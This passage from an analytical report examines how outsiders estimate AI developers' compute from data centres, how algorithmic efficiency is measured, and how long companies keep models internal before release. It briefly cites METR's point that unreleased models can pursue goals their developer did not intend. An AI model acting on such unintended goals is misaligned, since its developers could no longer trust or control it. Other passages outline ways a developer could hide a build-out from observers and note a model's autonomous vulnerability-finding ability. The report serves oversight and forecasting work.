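|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 | 40,000 | 2.0 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 | 48,000 | 1.6 |
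| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 79 | 111,000 | 0.7 |
| 4 | January 2028 (forecast) | 79 | 304,000 | 0.3 |
| 5 | July 2028 (forecast) | 79 | 401,000 | 0.2 |

The buildings appear to have the same capacity in satellite images. Epoch assigns them different amounts of computing because it assumes that Google fills each one with the chips it has at the time, and Google's chips keep improving. If the third building held the same mix as the second, the site would have 136,000 H100-equivalents instead of 199,000. Uncertainty about power alone gives a range of about 142,000 to 279,000. With both uncertainties included, the Omaha site could reasonably have between about 100,000 and 280,000.

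That estimate is still useful, but it depends on a conversion rate from power to computing that chip designers keep changing, whereas the plutonium yield of the Yongbyon reactor follows from physics. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven. These rates imply that the record sites get roughly 40 percent more computing out of each watt every year. An analyst who counts fans perfectly but uses last year's ratio will therefore substantially underestimate the site's capacity.

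### Coverage and months of notice

Epoch AI launched its database of frontier data centers in November 2025 with 13 American sites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimated that these sites held about 15 percent of the AI computing capacity that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. By September 2026, the database covered 86 sites and an estimated 44 percent. A later version lists 96 sites with 15.1 gigawatts of IT power.

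The estimate for 6 November 2026 is 45 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 30 to 78 percent. The interval is wide partly because the world total is also an estimate, which Epoch derives from financial reports and analysts' figures, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

An analyst who had found only 45 percent of China's silos would have badly misjudged the build-up. For AI the gap probably matters less, because Epoch looks for the largest new sites first. It mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024 or will stay below about 100 megawatts. A developer that wants a very large cluster in one place has to build the kind of site Epoch covers best.

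Such a project takes long enough to build that observers can spot it well before it opens. Among the sites in the original database, the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt of facility power ranged from 1 to 3.6 years. In Omaha, crews began clearing land in November 2021, and the first building opened about 28 months later. The roof of the third building was going up in March 2025, about 15 months before Epoch thinks it opened. Observers get less notice when a company reuses a building. The original Colossus occupies a former appliance factory, according to the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood, so satellites had no new shell to detect.

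Outsiders' forecasts of opening dates have been fairly good but too early. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected five sites to reach a gigawatt of facility power between January and July 2026. In its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, published a year later, two of them had clearly passed a gigawatt. New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon built for the AI developer Anthropic, had 1,037 megawatts of IT power, and Colossus 2, xAI's second site, had 946. Stargate Abilene had 824, or about a gigawatt with cooling included.

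The other two had fallen short. Microsoft's Fayetteville site, apparently the one the directory now calls Fairwater Atlanta, had 636 megawatts. Meta's Prometheus was not among the five largest sites, the smallest of which had 473 megawatts. Epoch has also moved its expected completion date for Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin from September 2027 to the second quarter of 2028. For warning purposes, predicting a date too early is better than predicting it too late, although Elazar's experience in 1973 suggests that too many early alarms do harm.

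Companies' own dates can be worse. In October 2024 Khazna, a data centre builder in the United Arab Emirates, said its new site in Ajman would be operating by the third quarter of 2025. The following April it announced that the steel structures were complete. The Federation of American Scientists found an image from earlier that month in which the foundations weren't finished, and the visible steelwork was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but its first date for the site was still more than a year too early, since it later moved the end of the initial phase to December 2026.

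### Testing the method in China

Epoch developed its method mainly on American sites, often using permits. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which Epoch studied in a report published on 6 November 2026, is a harder case. Epoch includes regulatory filings among its sources for Omaha but not for Horinger.

Satellite images were surprisingly informative about which buildings were running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the first land clearing to October 2023. Two of the site's three zones later got the dense cooling that AI chips need, so Epoch left out the third. In March 2026, water vapour was rising from one building's cooling towers, a sign that it was running. Another building had cooling towers but no vapour, and a crane still stood over it, so Epoch did not count it yet. By May, there were cars outside, and some of the fans had coloured fringes in the image, a sign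 that they were spinning, because satellite cameras record different colours a moment apart.

The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to tracking activity once construction ends. Horinger suggests they can at least show when a building starts operating. They are less useful for showing how heavily it is used.

Epoch estimated the three operating buildings at 170 megawatts of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish account of the study, gives a capacity of 286 megawatts for four buildings, including one not yet running. Epoch compared its estimate with the capacity of the substation (304 megawatts) and the backup generators (230 megawatts). Both are within about 20 percent of 286, which supports the power estimate but provides no evidence about the chips.

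Epoch used estimates of Huawei's chip sales and the usual delay before installation to arrive at about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. By Huawei's own figures, a 910C has 76 percent of the performance of an H100, so the 910Cs account for about 80,000 of the estimated total of 81,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch also assumed that about 76 percent of the racks were occupied, the reported rate for the surrounding district. If Huawei had filled every rack, the total would be about a third higher.

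The type of chip makes an even larger difference. Horinger needs about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, while Colossus 2 needs about 0.85. As a result, although Horinger has 18 percent of Colossus 2's power, it has only 7 percent of its computing capacity. An analyst who applied the American site's ratio to the Chinese one would have estimated 200,000 H100-equivalents, about two and a half times Epoch's figure.

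Horinger is good evidence that outsiders can measure a site's power in a country that discloses little. Huawei had announced the site, and the land clearing followed an official ceremony, so the case doesn't show that outsiders can find unannounced sites there.

### Who uses the chips, and for what

Even a perfect estimate of a site's capacity does not show who is using it. Developers often rent from cloud companies under secret contracts, and several customers may share a site. A change of tenant may not alter anything on the roof that a satellite could photograph. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the first Colossus data center and Anthropic as its user. It also suggests that Google DeepMind uses the chips at Omaha, but marks this as speculative.

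Satellite images don't show whether a data centre is for training models or for inference, which means running finished models to answer users. TechNode (2026), citing people familiar with the matter, reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia and use them for inference, with no current plans for training. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* relays a report, also based on an unnamed source, that another Chinese developer, Z.ai, will use its new site to train models. The two sites might look much the same from above, and a company could change its plans after the pictures were taken.

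In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that it is difficult to determine the number, type or power consumption of chips from satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists concedes that images cannot show the chips but argues that they are still useful for checking construction and roughly estimating capacity. Better sensors may narrow the disagreement a little. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, records heat at a resolution of up to 3.5 metres. This could help show whether a data hall is running, but it would be much harder to tell from the heat what the chips were calculating.

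It is also unclear how much computing a developer can use for a single training run. During training, the chips work on separate parts of the job and repeatedly exchange results. The exchange is fastest within one building, which is why developers want such large sites. But they can link sites by optical fibre and use methods that exchange results less often. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centres.

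Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* describes training across buildings and campuses as a growing focus for the industry, and groups Google's Omaha sites with those in nearby Council Bluffs, Iowa, as one cluster. If Google trains models across that cluster, the 199,000 H100-equivalents in Omaha could be part of a larger machine. China may have gone further. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* describes a test network that links 40 cities and reportedly achieves 98 percent of the efficiency of a single data centre. This is weak evidence that anyone could train a frontier model this way, because Introl is a vendor and the figure is a claim about the network.

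An outsider can't treat a company's largest site as the limit on its largest training run, because several sites may work together on one run. A single site may also divide its chips among many jobs. The company's total capacity is a safer upper limit, but calculating it requires knowing what the company rents.

### Could a developer hide a build-out?

When Epoch launched its database, it argued that the massive chillers at large data centres are hard to hide. This is convincing for a new gigawatt site, which uses as much electricity as a city, has to get rid of the resulting heat, and needs generators and a grid connection. But developers can avoid building such a site in several ways.

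Renting is the most important way for a company to obscure how much computing capacity it has. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that Chinese companies get about a fifth of their computing capacity from data centres abroad. For capacity suitable for training the most advanced models, the share is about a third, or roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, which is more than all of Colossus 2. The buildings may be conspicuous. One in Johor, Malaysia, a region where Chinese companies rent capacity, is the fifth-largest site in Epoch's directory by power. But outsiders can't see who has rented how much. ChinaTalk's estimate of the rented share was more than a third in April 2026, before it changed its model.

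According to ChinaTalk, a US rule issued on 16 November requires a licence to supply chips to foreign data centres that give Chinese companies access to the equivalent of more than about 760 H100s. Operators that do not answer questions about their customers risk being treated as violators. The US government could therefore learn much more about the data centres' tenants, though the public might not learn any of it.

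A developer could also spread its chips over many smaller sites. Strider's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) cites a count of more than 250 AI data centres that Chinese organisations had built or announced by mid-2024. Nineteen 50-megawatt sites would match the power of Colossus 2, and each would be smaller than the sites Epoch covers well. Training across them would require fibre links and slow the exchange of data between chips. Inference needs no such links, because separate copies of a model can run at separate sites. It would therefore be easier to conceal heavy use of a model this way than to conceal its training.

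Disguise has a weaker record. The Star's *China goes rural with data centres in quest to power AI* (2026) describes Huawei's largest data centre, in Guizhou province, as a cluster of European-style buildings with a clock tower and an arched bridge. But a news agency photographed and identified it, so the design seems to be decoration. Amazon's standard buildings are a more serious problem because they have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of its AI chips. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips get denser. A state determined to hide a site might copy Syria's buried cooling pipes, though a large data centre would still need a lot of power.

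Nearly all the sites Epoch has measured belong to companies that announced them, applied for permits or were seeking customers and investors. Its record is therefore good evidence of how well the method works on ordinary commercial build-outs, but much weaker evidence of how well it would work if an owner tried to hide one.

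## Inferring capability from computing capacity when methods keep improving

Suppose outside analysts have counted a developer's chips correctly and even know how many of them worked on a particular training run. They still can't tell how capable the new model will be, because developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same amount of computing. Researchers allow for this by converting training compute into effective compute:

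effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency compares today's methods with those of a reference year. If developers now need a third of the compute they needed a year ago to reach the same test score, efficiency has tripled, and a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP achieves what would have taken 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP last year.

Satellite images and permits help outsiders estimate computing capacity, but not how efficiently developers use it. Outsiders estimate that efficiency, which reflects better training data as well as better methods, from models that developers have already released.

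### Three estimates

The most widely cited estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected test results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and started from a known equation for a model's error in predicting text:

error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text, and the other letters are constants. The researchers also assumed that each parameter and each token becomes more effective by a fixed percentage every year, and chose the two percentages that best fitted the data. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two percentages together give the growth in efficiency. They found that the compute needed for a given score halved about every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold gain per year, which most people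 round to three.

Their 95 percent confidence interval, 4.5 to 14.3 months, corresponds to a yearly gain of 1.8 to 6.4 times. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review by someone who worked on that paper, gives a much wider interval of 1.5 to 64 times with updated data. The estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out post-training, in which developers teach the model to follow instructions and reason through problems.

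Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index to put 179 models on a single scale. They then assumed that:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

In this equation, k is the benefit of extra compute when the methods stay the same, and b is the quality of the methods. Estimating k required models of different sizes that shared one training recipe. Only three such families had enough data, all from Meta (Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1), with four models each. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

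The range around that figure was 1 to 50, mostly because k is very uncertain. The first two families imply yearly gains of 5x and 4x, but Llama 3.1 implies 20x. The researchers could not explain the difference. They trusted the Llama 3.1 figure less but saw no strong reason to drop it. The estimate is not very firm because it depends heavily on twelve models from one company.

The highest of the three estimates comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI. Scher used a simpler method. For each level of capability, he fitted a line through the first model to reach it and every later model that reached it with less compute than any before. A weighted average of the slopes gives roughly 60x a year, and the median gives 16x. His overall guess was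 20x, with an 80 percent interval from 2x to 200x.

These slopes depend a lot on which model comes first. xAI's Grok 3 reached one level about a week before Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had apparently used much less compute. Nobody had found a tenfold improvement in that week, but the trend line for that level shows the compute needed falling 30,000-fold a year, and it stays very steep even without Grok 3. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* argued that results like this show the method is unreliable. The commenter and Scher disagreed less about the rate, though. For the following year, the commenter forecast a fall of about 13x and Scher forecast 20x.

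Scher also measured a different quantity, catch-up progress, which is how quickly the computing needed to match an existing model falls. Followers know that the goal is achievable, and they can train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one (distillation). The leading developer has neither advantage when pursuing a capability that no model has yet reached. The catch-up rate is therefore suitable for estimating how soon many groups could match today's best model, but it probably overstates how much advances in methods will improve the next frontier model.

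Some estimates do nearly agree. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists the 2024 estimate alongside Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's guess of about 4x a year and about 3x from a study of falling prices. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also finds that estimates from training and from prices match. The agreement would be more reassuring if they measured the same thing, but the price study concerns the cost of running models, and the 2024 estimate uses data that end in 2023.

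The range has not narrowed much since. Epoch AI guesses 10x a year for all of training, with an 80 percent interval of 2x to 50x, and *The Closing Window* (August 2026) still gives 3x to 60x. Developers publish too little about their post-training compute for outsiders to measure progress there. The 2024 estimate also assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. According to one critic, correcting this could lower the estimated growth rate by a factor of up to nine.

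### The size of the error

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. Suppose analysts know that figure exactly and are uncertain only about efficiency:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Effective compute after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1x (low end of the 2025 range) | 5x | 25x |
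| 3x (2024 estimate) | 15x | 225x |
| 6x (2025 estimate) | 30x | 900x |
| 50x (high end of the 2025 range) | 250x | 62,500x |

After one year, the two central estimates differ by a factor of two, and the ends of the range by a factor of 50. The estimate for the Yongbyon reactor was 5.1 kilograms of plutonium a year, plus or minus 24 percent, so the top of the range is only about 1.6 times the bottom. Doubling this margin of error, to make it more comparable with a 95 percent interval, would still leave a ratio of less than three.

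The error in a reactor estimate also shrinks with years of observation, while the error from a wrong growth rate compounds. After two years, the highest estimate of effective compute is 2,500 times the lowest.

However, a 50-fold error in effective compute leads to a much smaller error in capability, because capability rises with the logarithm of compute. In the equation from Ho and colleagues, a year's fivefold increase in compute adds k × ln 5. Using the figures from the first Llama family, that is 0.29 units, and a year of better methods adds 0.30. With Llama 3.1, compute adds only 0.19, but methods add 0.40. All three families give a total of 0.58 or 0.59 units a year. This is close to the observed trend of 0.55 units a year, and 0.55 units is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

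This happens because the researchers fitted all three families to the same record of progress, so a smaller contribution from compute in any family means a larger one from methods. Analysts can therefore forecast the frontier reasonably well by extending the trend, without knowing how much each factor contributes.

They do need to know this when a developer's compute departs from the trend. If compute stayed flat for a year, better methods alone would add about 0.1 to 0.5 units, or two to eleven months of normal progress. Extending a trend also gives no warning when a developer suddenly finds a much better method.

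### Jumps, and differences between developers

Some evidence suggests that methods improve in jumps. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares old and new designs in small experiments. It attributes 72 percent of the measured gain, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the transformer, the design behind most current language models. A better balance between model size and training data accounts for most of the rest.

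The gain from the transformer also grew with scale. Epoch AI reports that the newer design was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolating to 10²³ FLOP gives a factor of more than 20,000, but the experiments went only to 10¹⁸. If the pattern is real, outsiders who test a new method on modest hardware could badly underestimate how much it would help a company with a very large cluster.

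Developers also differ in how efficiently they use compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It found that, even after adjusting for release date and developer, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of their compute as those at the 10th, so even two models from the same company can differ this much.

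But they found that secret methods could account for much less of the performance at the frontier, where compute explained 80 to 90 percent of it. Training compute rose nearly 5,000-fold between the best model of the first period and the best of the last, a far larger gap than any difference in efficiency. This is probably the best argument for counting chips to give warning, since a developer without a great many of them is unlikely to take the lead, whatever its methods. However, the data end before the release of GPT-5, and the scores come from a single exam-style benchmark.

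GPT-5 is an exception to the rule that better models take more training compute. Each earlier generation of GPT had been roughly 100 times larger than the one before. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the pattern. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that it very likely used less than GPT-4.5. This is an outside estimate, because OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model. If it is right, ranking the two models by training compute would wrongly place GPT-4.5 above GPT-5 in capability.

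A change of method explains this. Before releasing its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, OpenAI had privately developed reasoning techniques that made extra post-training much more effective. Developers could then cut pre-training about tenfold without losing performance. Epoch AI gives the example of a model that cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new techniques, the same $2 million of post-training could produce an equally good model from $20 million of pre-training. OpenAI apparently chose to scale up post-training as far as it could on a smaller model because it faced pressure from competitors and larger experiments would have taken too long.

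GPT-5 was not an isolated case. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute. If their compute had grown fivefold a year, they would have used more than 50 times as much as GPT-4 by the end of that period. The fivefold rate describes the largest training runs, which did not always produce the best models.

OpenAI's total computing was a more accurate indicator of its capabilities. Its estimated spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* adds that, according to media reports, most of the company's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving users. Outsiders who tracked the company's total computing would at least have expected improvement.

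### DeepSeek

On 26 December 2024 DeepSeek, a Chinese developer owned by a hedge fund, released a model called V3 with a detailed technical report. V3 had 671 billion parameters but used only 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens in 2.788 million hours of chip time, using Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. In *DeepSeek v3*, the programmer Simon Willison compared V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which had taken 11 times as many hours to train and seemed to be the weaker model.

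Outsiders could check whether DeepSeek's figures, which some people doubted, were possible. Multiplying six by 37 billion parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours, so each chip averaged about 340 trillion operations a second. That is 17 percent of its peak speed in 8-bit calculations, which DeepSeek used for part of the training, so the claimed hours were enough to train the claimed model. The same formula gives about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Llama 3.1, again 11 times as much as for DeepSeek's model.

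Llama 3.1 405B had come out only five months earlier. Efficiency should have risen by a factor of 1.6 in that time at 3x a year, or 2.1 at 6x a year. The comparison somewhat overstates DeepSeek's advantage, because the Llama model was reputed to use a lot of compute for its capability. Still, anyone who had counted DeepSeek's chips and assumed average methods would have underestimated V3.

DeepSeek priced the chip time at $2 an hour, for a total of about $5.6 million. It said this covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and experiments. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, a newsletter article by a researcher who builds open models, estimates that pre-training experiments probably used two to four times the reported compute. It puts the cost of running the company for a year closer to $500 million. heise online's *DeepSeek*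 reports that the industry analysts SemiAnalysis also thought the true bill was far higher. A newcomer would have to spend more than $5.6 million to build V3, although that was a fair price for one training run.

Few people outside the field paid attention until DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, on 20 January 2025. A week later Nvidia's shares fell by about 17 percent, cutting its market value by nearly $600 billion. Investors seem to have concluded that AI would need far fewer chips. According to The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, senior policymakers from the Biden and Trump administrations professed surprise, and many leading American developers were surprised too.

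Most of the evidence had been public for weeks or months. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (August 2024), a paper on a low-cost computing cluster, cites a series of DeepSeek papers from January 2024 onwards. V3's two main design features had already appeared in its predecessor, V2, that spring. One reduced the memory the model needed, and the other used only a small part of the model for each token. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) recounts that DeepSeek's chief executive also said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The ban gave the company an obvious reason to look for efficiency.

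The Cipher Brief adds some weaker signs, such as glowing profiles in the Chinese press from 2023 and a large new office. Many start-ups that failed must have had both, so Wohlstetter would have called these signs noise. The article admits that it has the benefit of hindsight. It also reports that some Pentagon employees were using DeepSeek's chatbot by the autumn of 2024. Because intelligence agencies' work is classified, outsiders cannot tell how much the agencies knew.

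On balance, the evidence was mostly unread, which fits the orthodox account of surprise. The V2 paper could have supported a strategic warning that a Chinese company was getting unusually good results from limited hardware, but not a prediction of V3's release date or scores. Throughout, outsiders lacked a reliable count of DeepSeek's chips. Estimates ranged from the equivalent of 20,000 to 50,000 A100s, the generation before the H100.

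DeepSeek was also an unusually easy case, because it published its methods. The leading American developers mostly don't.

### Indirect traces of new methods

When a company does not publish its methods, analysts can still look for traces of them. In early 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving as an air force lieutenant, searched foreign physics journals in a Voronezh library for responses to his work on uranium fission. He found none, and noticed that the leading American and British physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin.

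Flyorov was right that American physicists were withholding fission papers, which they had begun to do in 1940. But he could not tell from their silence how far they had got, and the first reactor did not run until December 1942. It is also unclear how much his letter mattered, because Soviet spies had already reported on British bomb research in 1941.

His inference worked because physicists normally published quickly, and a whole group of well-known ones had stopped publishing on one subject with an obvious military use. Commercial AI developers normally keep some of their work private. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 in March 2023 already left out the model's size and training compute, so a missing paper on any particular method proves very little. It would mean more if a company that usually publishes, as DeepSeek does, stopped. It might also be useful to look for a subject that a company stops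 publishing on while it keeps publishing on others. Even then, the researchers may have changed jobs or given up on the idea.

Published papers pose the opposite problem because there are too many of them. Epoch AI cites an OpenAI researcher's remark that many innovations look good at small scale but fail at large scale. Outsiders usually can't afford to test which ones will work at large scale, so they know about an idea long before they can tell whether it matters.

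Hiring and purchasing can show what a company is working on, but not whether the work succeeded. A run of job advertisements for one speciality suggests a new effort, and the revenue of companies that sell training data indicates how much developers are spending on post-training. Surge AI, one such company, reportedly took in more than $1 billion.

Prices come closer to measuring how much a developer's methods have improved. A developer that cuts its price sharply without losing quality may have found a more efficient method, but it may also have bought better chips or accepted a lower profit or a loss. Researchers can remove some of this ambiguity by studying open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. Several companies sell access to the same model, so competition pushes the price towards cost. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* attributes about 1.3x of the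 yearly fall in these prices to hardware and about 3x to better methods.

Outside analysts can observe a model's price and behaviour only after its release. Once o1 was released, users could see that it spent time reasoning before it answered, which was enough to show rivals that the approach worked. Interconnects expected many teams to repeat OpenAI's achievement at a tenth of the cost.

### How quickly methods spread

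Secrecy about methods may not last long enough to matter much. Researchers change employers, papers eventually appear, and competitors learn from a released model's outputs. Recent estimates put open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI expects even models that run on a personal computer to match today's frontier capabilities in less than a year.

Open-weight models help analysts measure efficiency because analysts can test them directly and see how many parameters they have. Developers often also report how much text they used for training, which lets analysts calculate the training compute. If each new open model showed how efficient the frontier was, analysts would have to extrapolate over only four months instead of a year, and the 50-fold range would shrink to less than fourfold. In practice the estimates are less accurate, because the efficiency of an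 open model that learned from a closed one reflects progress in catching up rather than progress at the frontier.

It helps much less with warning. By the time the open model appears, the closed one has been on sale for about four months, and any surprise has already happened. Those four months also don't include the delay before the closed model was released.

Analysts can also look for a change in the overall pace of progress. Ho and colleagues tested a method for this on simulated scores. When progress doubled in speed across all models, they could usually detect it two to three months later, but they got false alarms in 38 percent of the simulations in which nothing had changed. When they applied the method to real data up to 2025, they found that progress had sped up 1.95-fold in April 2024, just short of the twofold threshold for raising an alarm.

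## Detecting models that are in use inside a company but not released

Outsiders measure a developer's methods by testing its released models, but the company may already be using better models internally. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that such models pose risks even if no customer ever uses them, because thieves can steal a model, employees can misuse it, and it can pursue goals its developer did not intend.

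Satellite images can't show which model a data centre is running, so outsiders have to rely on company statements, leaks, remarks by staff, published results and accidents.

### Six models and their release lags

To calculate a release lag, an outsider needs to know when the model first worked and when the company released it, and both dates are harder to establish than one might expect.

| Model | Existed by | Public evidence from | Kind of evidence | Release | Lag |
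|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | February 2023 | Microsoft chatbot running an unnamed OpenAI model | March 2023 | About 7 months |
| o1 | November 2023 | November 2023 | Leak about a project called Q* | September 2024 | At least 10 months |
| OpenAI's olympiad model | July 2025 | July 2025 | Company announcement | Still held back in late August 2025 | More than 1 month |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | At most about a month after internal use began | Published test results | No release planned | No end date |
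| GPT-6 Astra | August 2026, possibly April | July 2026 | Rumours, then a company statement | September 2026, to selected customers | 1 to 4 months |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | September 2026 | September 2026 | Published proof | Still unreleased in late November 2026 | At least 2 months |

How long OpenAI had GPT-4 before releasing it depends on what counts as a working model. *How useful is the information you get*, a post by Buck and Anders on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, puts it at about seven months, counted from the end of pre-training. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, an Apollo Research report by Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), gives six months of internal availability. Some outsiders used GPT-4 before its official release. In February 2023 Microsoft launched a chatbot in Bing that ran on an unnamed new OpenAI model, and five weeks later it confirmed that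 the model was GPT-4.

The starting date for o1 comes from a leak. Press reports in November 2023 described an OpenAI project called Q*, which Buck and Anders treat as an early form of o1. The work may have succeeded some time before the leak, so the gap before o1's release was at least ten months.

In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) reported in late August that OpenAI would not release the model for months. Such a model may never be released under its own name. If the company uses its methods in a later product instead, the lag before public release has no clear end.

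METR evaluated an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026. According to Buck and Anders, Anthropic did not plan to release the model but published test results a month after starting to use it internally.

Astra's starting date is the least certain. Reuters's *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* reported the first firm evidence, a statement OpenAI made on 7 August 2026, four weeks before the launch. Two weeks before that statement, *OpenAI下一代模型，被曝8月提前上线* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, relayed guesses that GPT-6 was already in use inside the company in mid-July. It also repeated a rumour that an unreleased OpenAI model, probably the same one, had solved a difficult mathematics problem by the end of April. If the rumour is right, the lag between internal use and launch was about four months.

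The release date also depends on what counts as a release. Schoon (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, 'the world’s most intelligent and aligned model'*, noted on 3 September that most people couldn't use the model yet. OpenAI's list of releases gives 7 October as the date of GPT-6's worldwide rollout in ChatGPT.

All six models in the table come from OpenAI or Anthropic, and outsiders eventually heard about all of them. The table would not include a model that a company used for a year and then dropped without telling anyone. The lags are therefore a poor guide to how long the best-hidden models stay hidden.

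### How the evidence gets out

Company announcements can be the most precise evidence, but the company decides what to disclose and when. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra*, published two days before the model's launch, that Astra had met the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in its safety policy. Under that policy, this meant the model could find new vulnerabilities in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without human direction. The warning was unusually specific, but hardly anyone outside OpenAI could test the model.

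OpenAI went further on 22 November 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the company's internal measurements of how well its models predict text. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. The usual score is the logarithm of perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss:

log-perplexity = −(average of ln p)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to each actual next token in text kept out of its training data. A lower score is better. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives scores of about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for the model that began producing major mathematical results. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the right token rose from about 40 percent to 47 percent. Pachocki concedes that it was not obvious in advance which abilities would appear at which score, so an outsider who had known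 both scores a year earlier would still not have known to expect the mathematical results.

The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's perplexity chart as showing a huge leap from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the next internal model. The chart let outsiders compare an unreleased model with released ones on the same scale, which they can rarely do. But the chart covers only pre-training. It shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart, because most of OpenAI's progress in between came from reasoning and other post-training. The researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of held-out text.

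Leaks depend less on the company's choices, but they tend to reveal names and dates rather than abilities. In July 2025, according to AI Frontiers, a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. This shows that xAI had many models it was not selling, but some of the 52 may have been versions of one another, and the number alone does not show how capable the best one was.

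Rumours about release dates can at least be checked afterwards. In July 2026, 新智元 quoted a well-known leaker who claimed that OpenAI had brought the release of GPT-6 forward from September to August and would skip versions 5.7 to 5.9. The model was released as GPT-6 on 3 September, so the leaker was right about the name and missed the month by a few days. That is accurate for a rumour, but readers in July had no way to distinguish it from the many that turn out to be worthless.

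Remarks by staff often come too late to serve as a warning. Stix and colleagues cite an Anthropic employee who told a journalist in 2023 that the company had a model "as capable as ChatGPT" in May 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, so Anthropic had apparently kept a comparable model to itself for at least six months. Such remarks can also be vague. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier, but he did not specify whether he meant the version released in June 2024 or the one released that October. The lag between training and release could have been anywhere from two to nine months.

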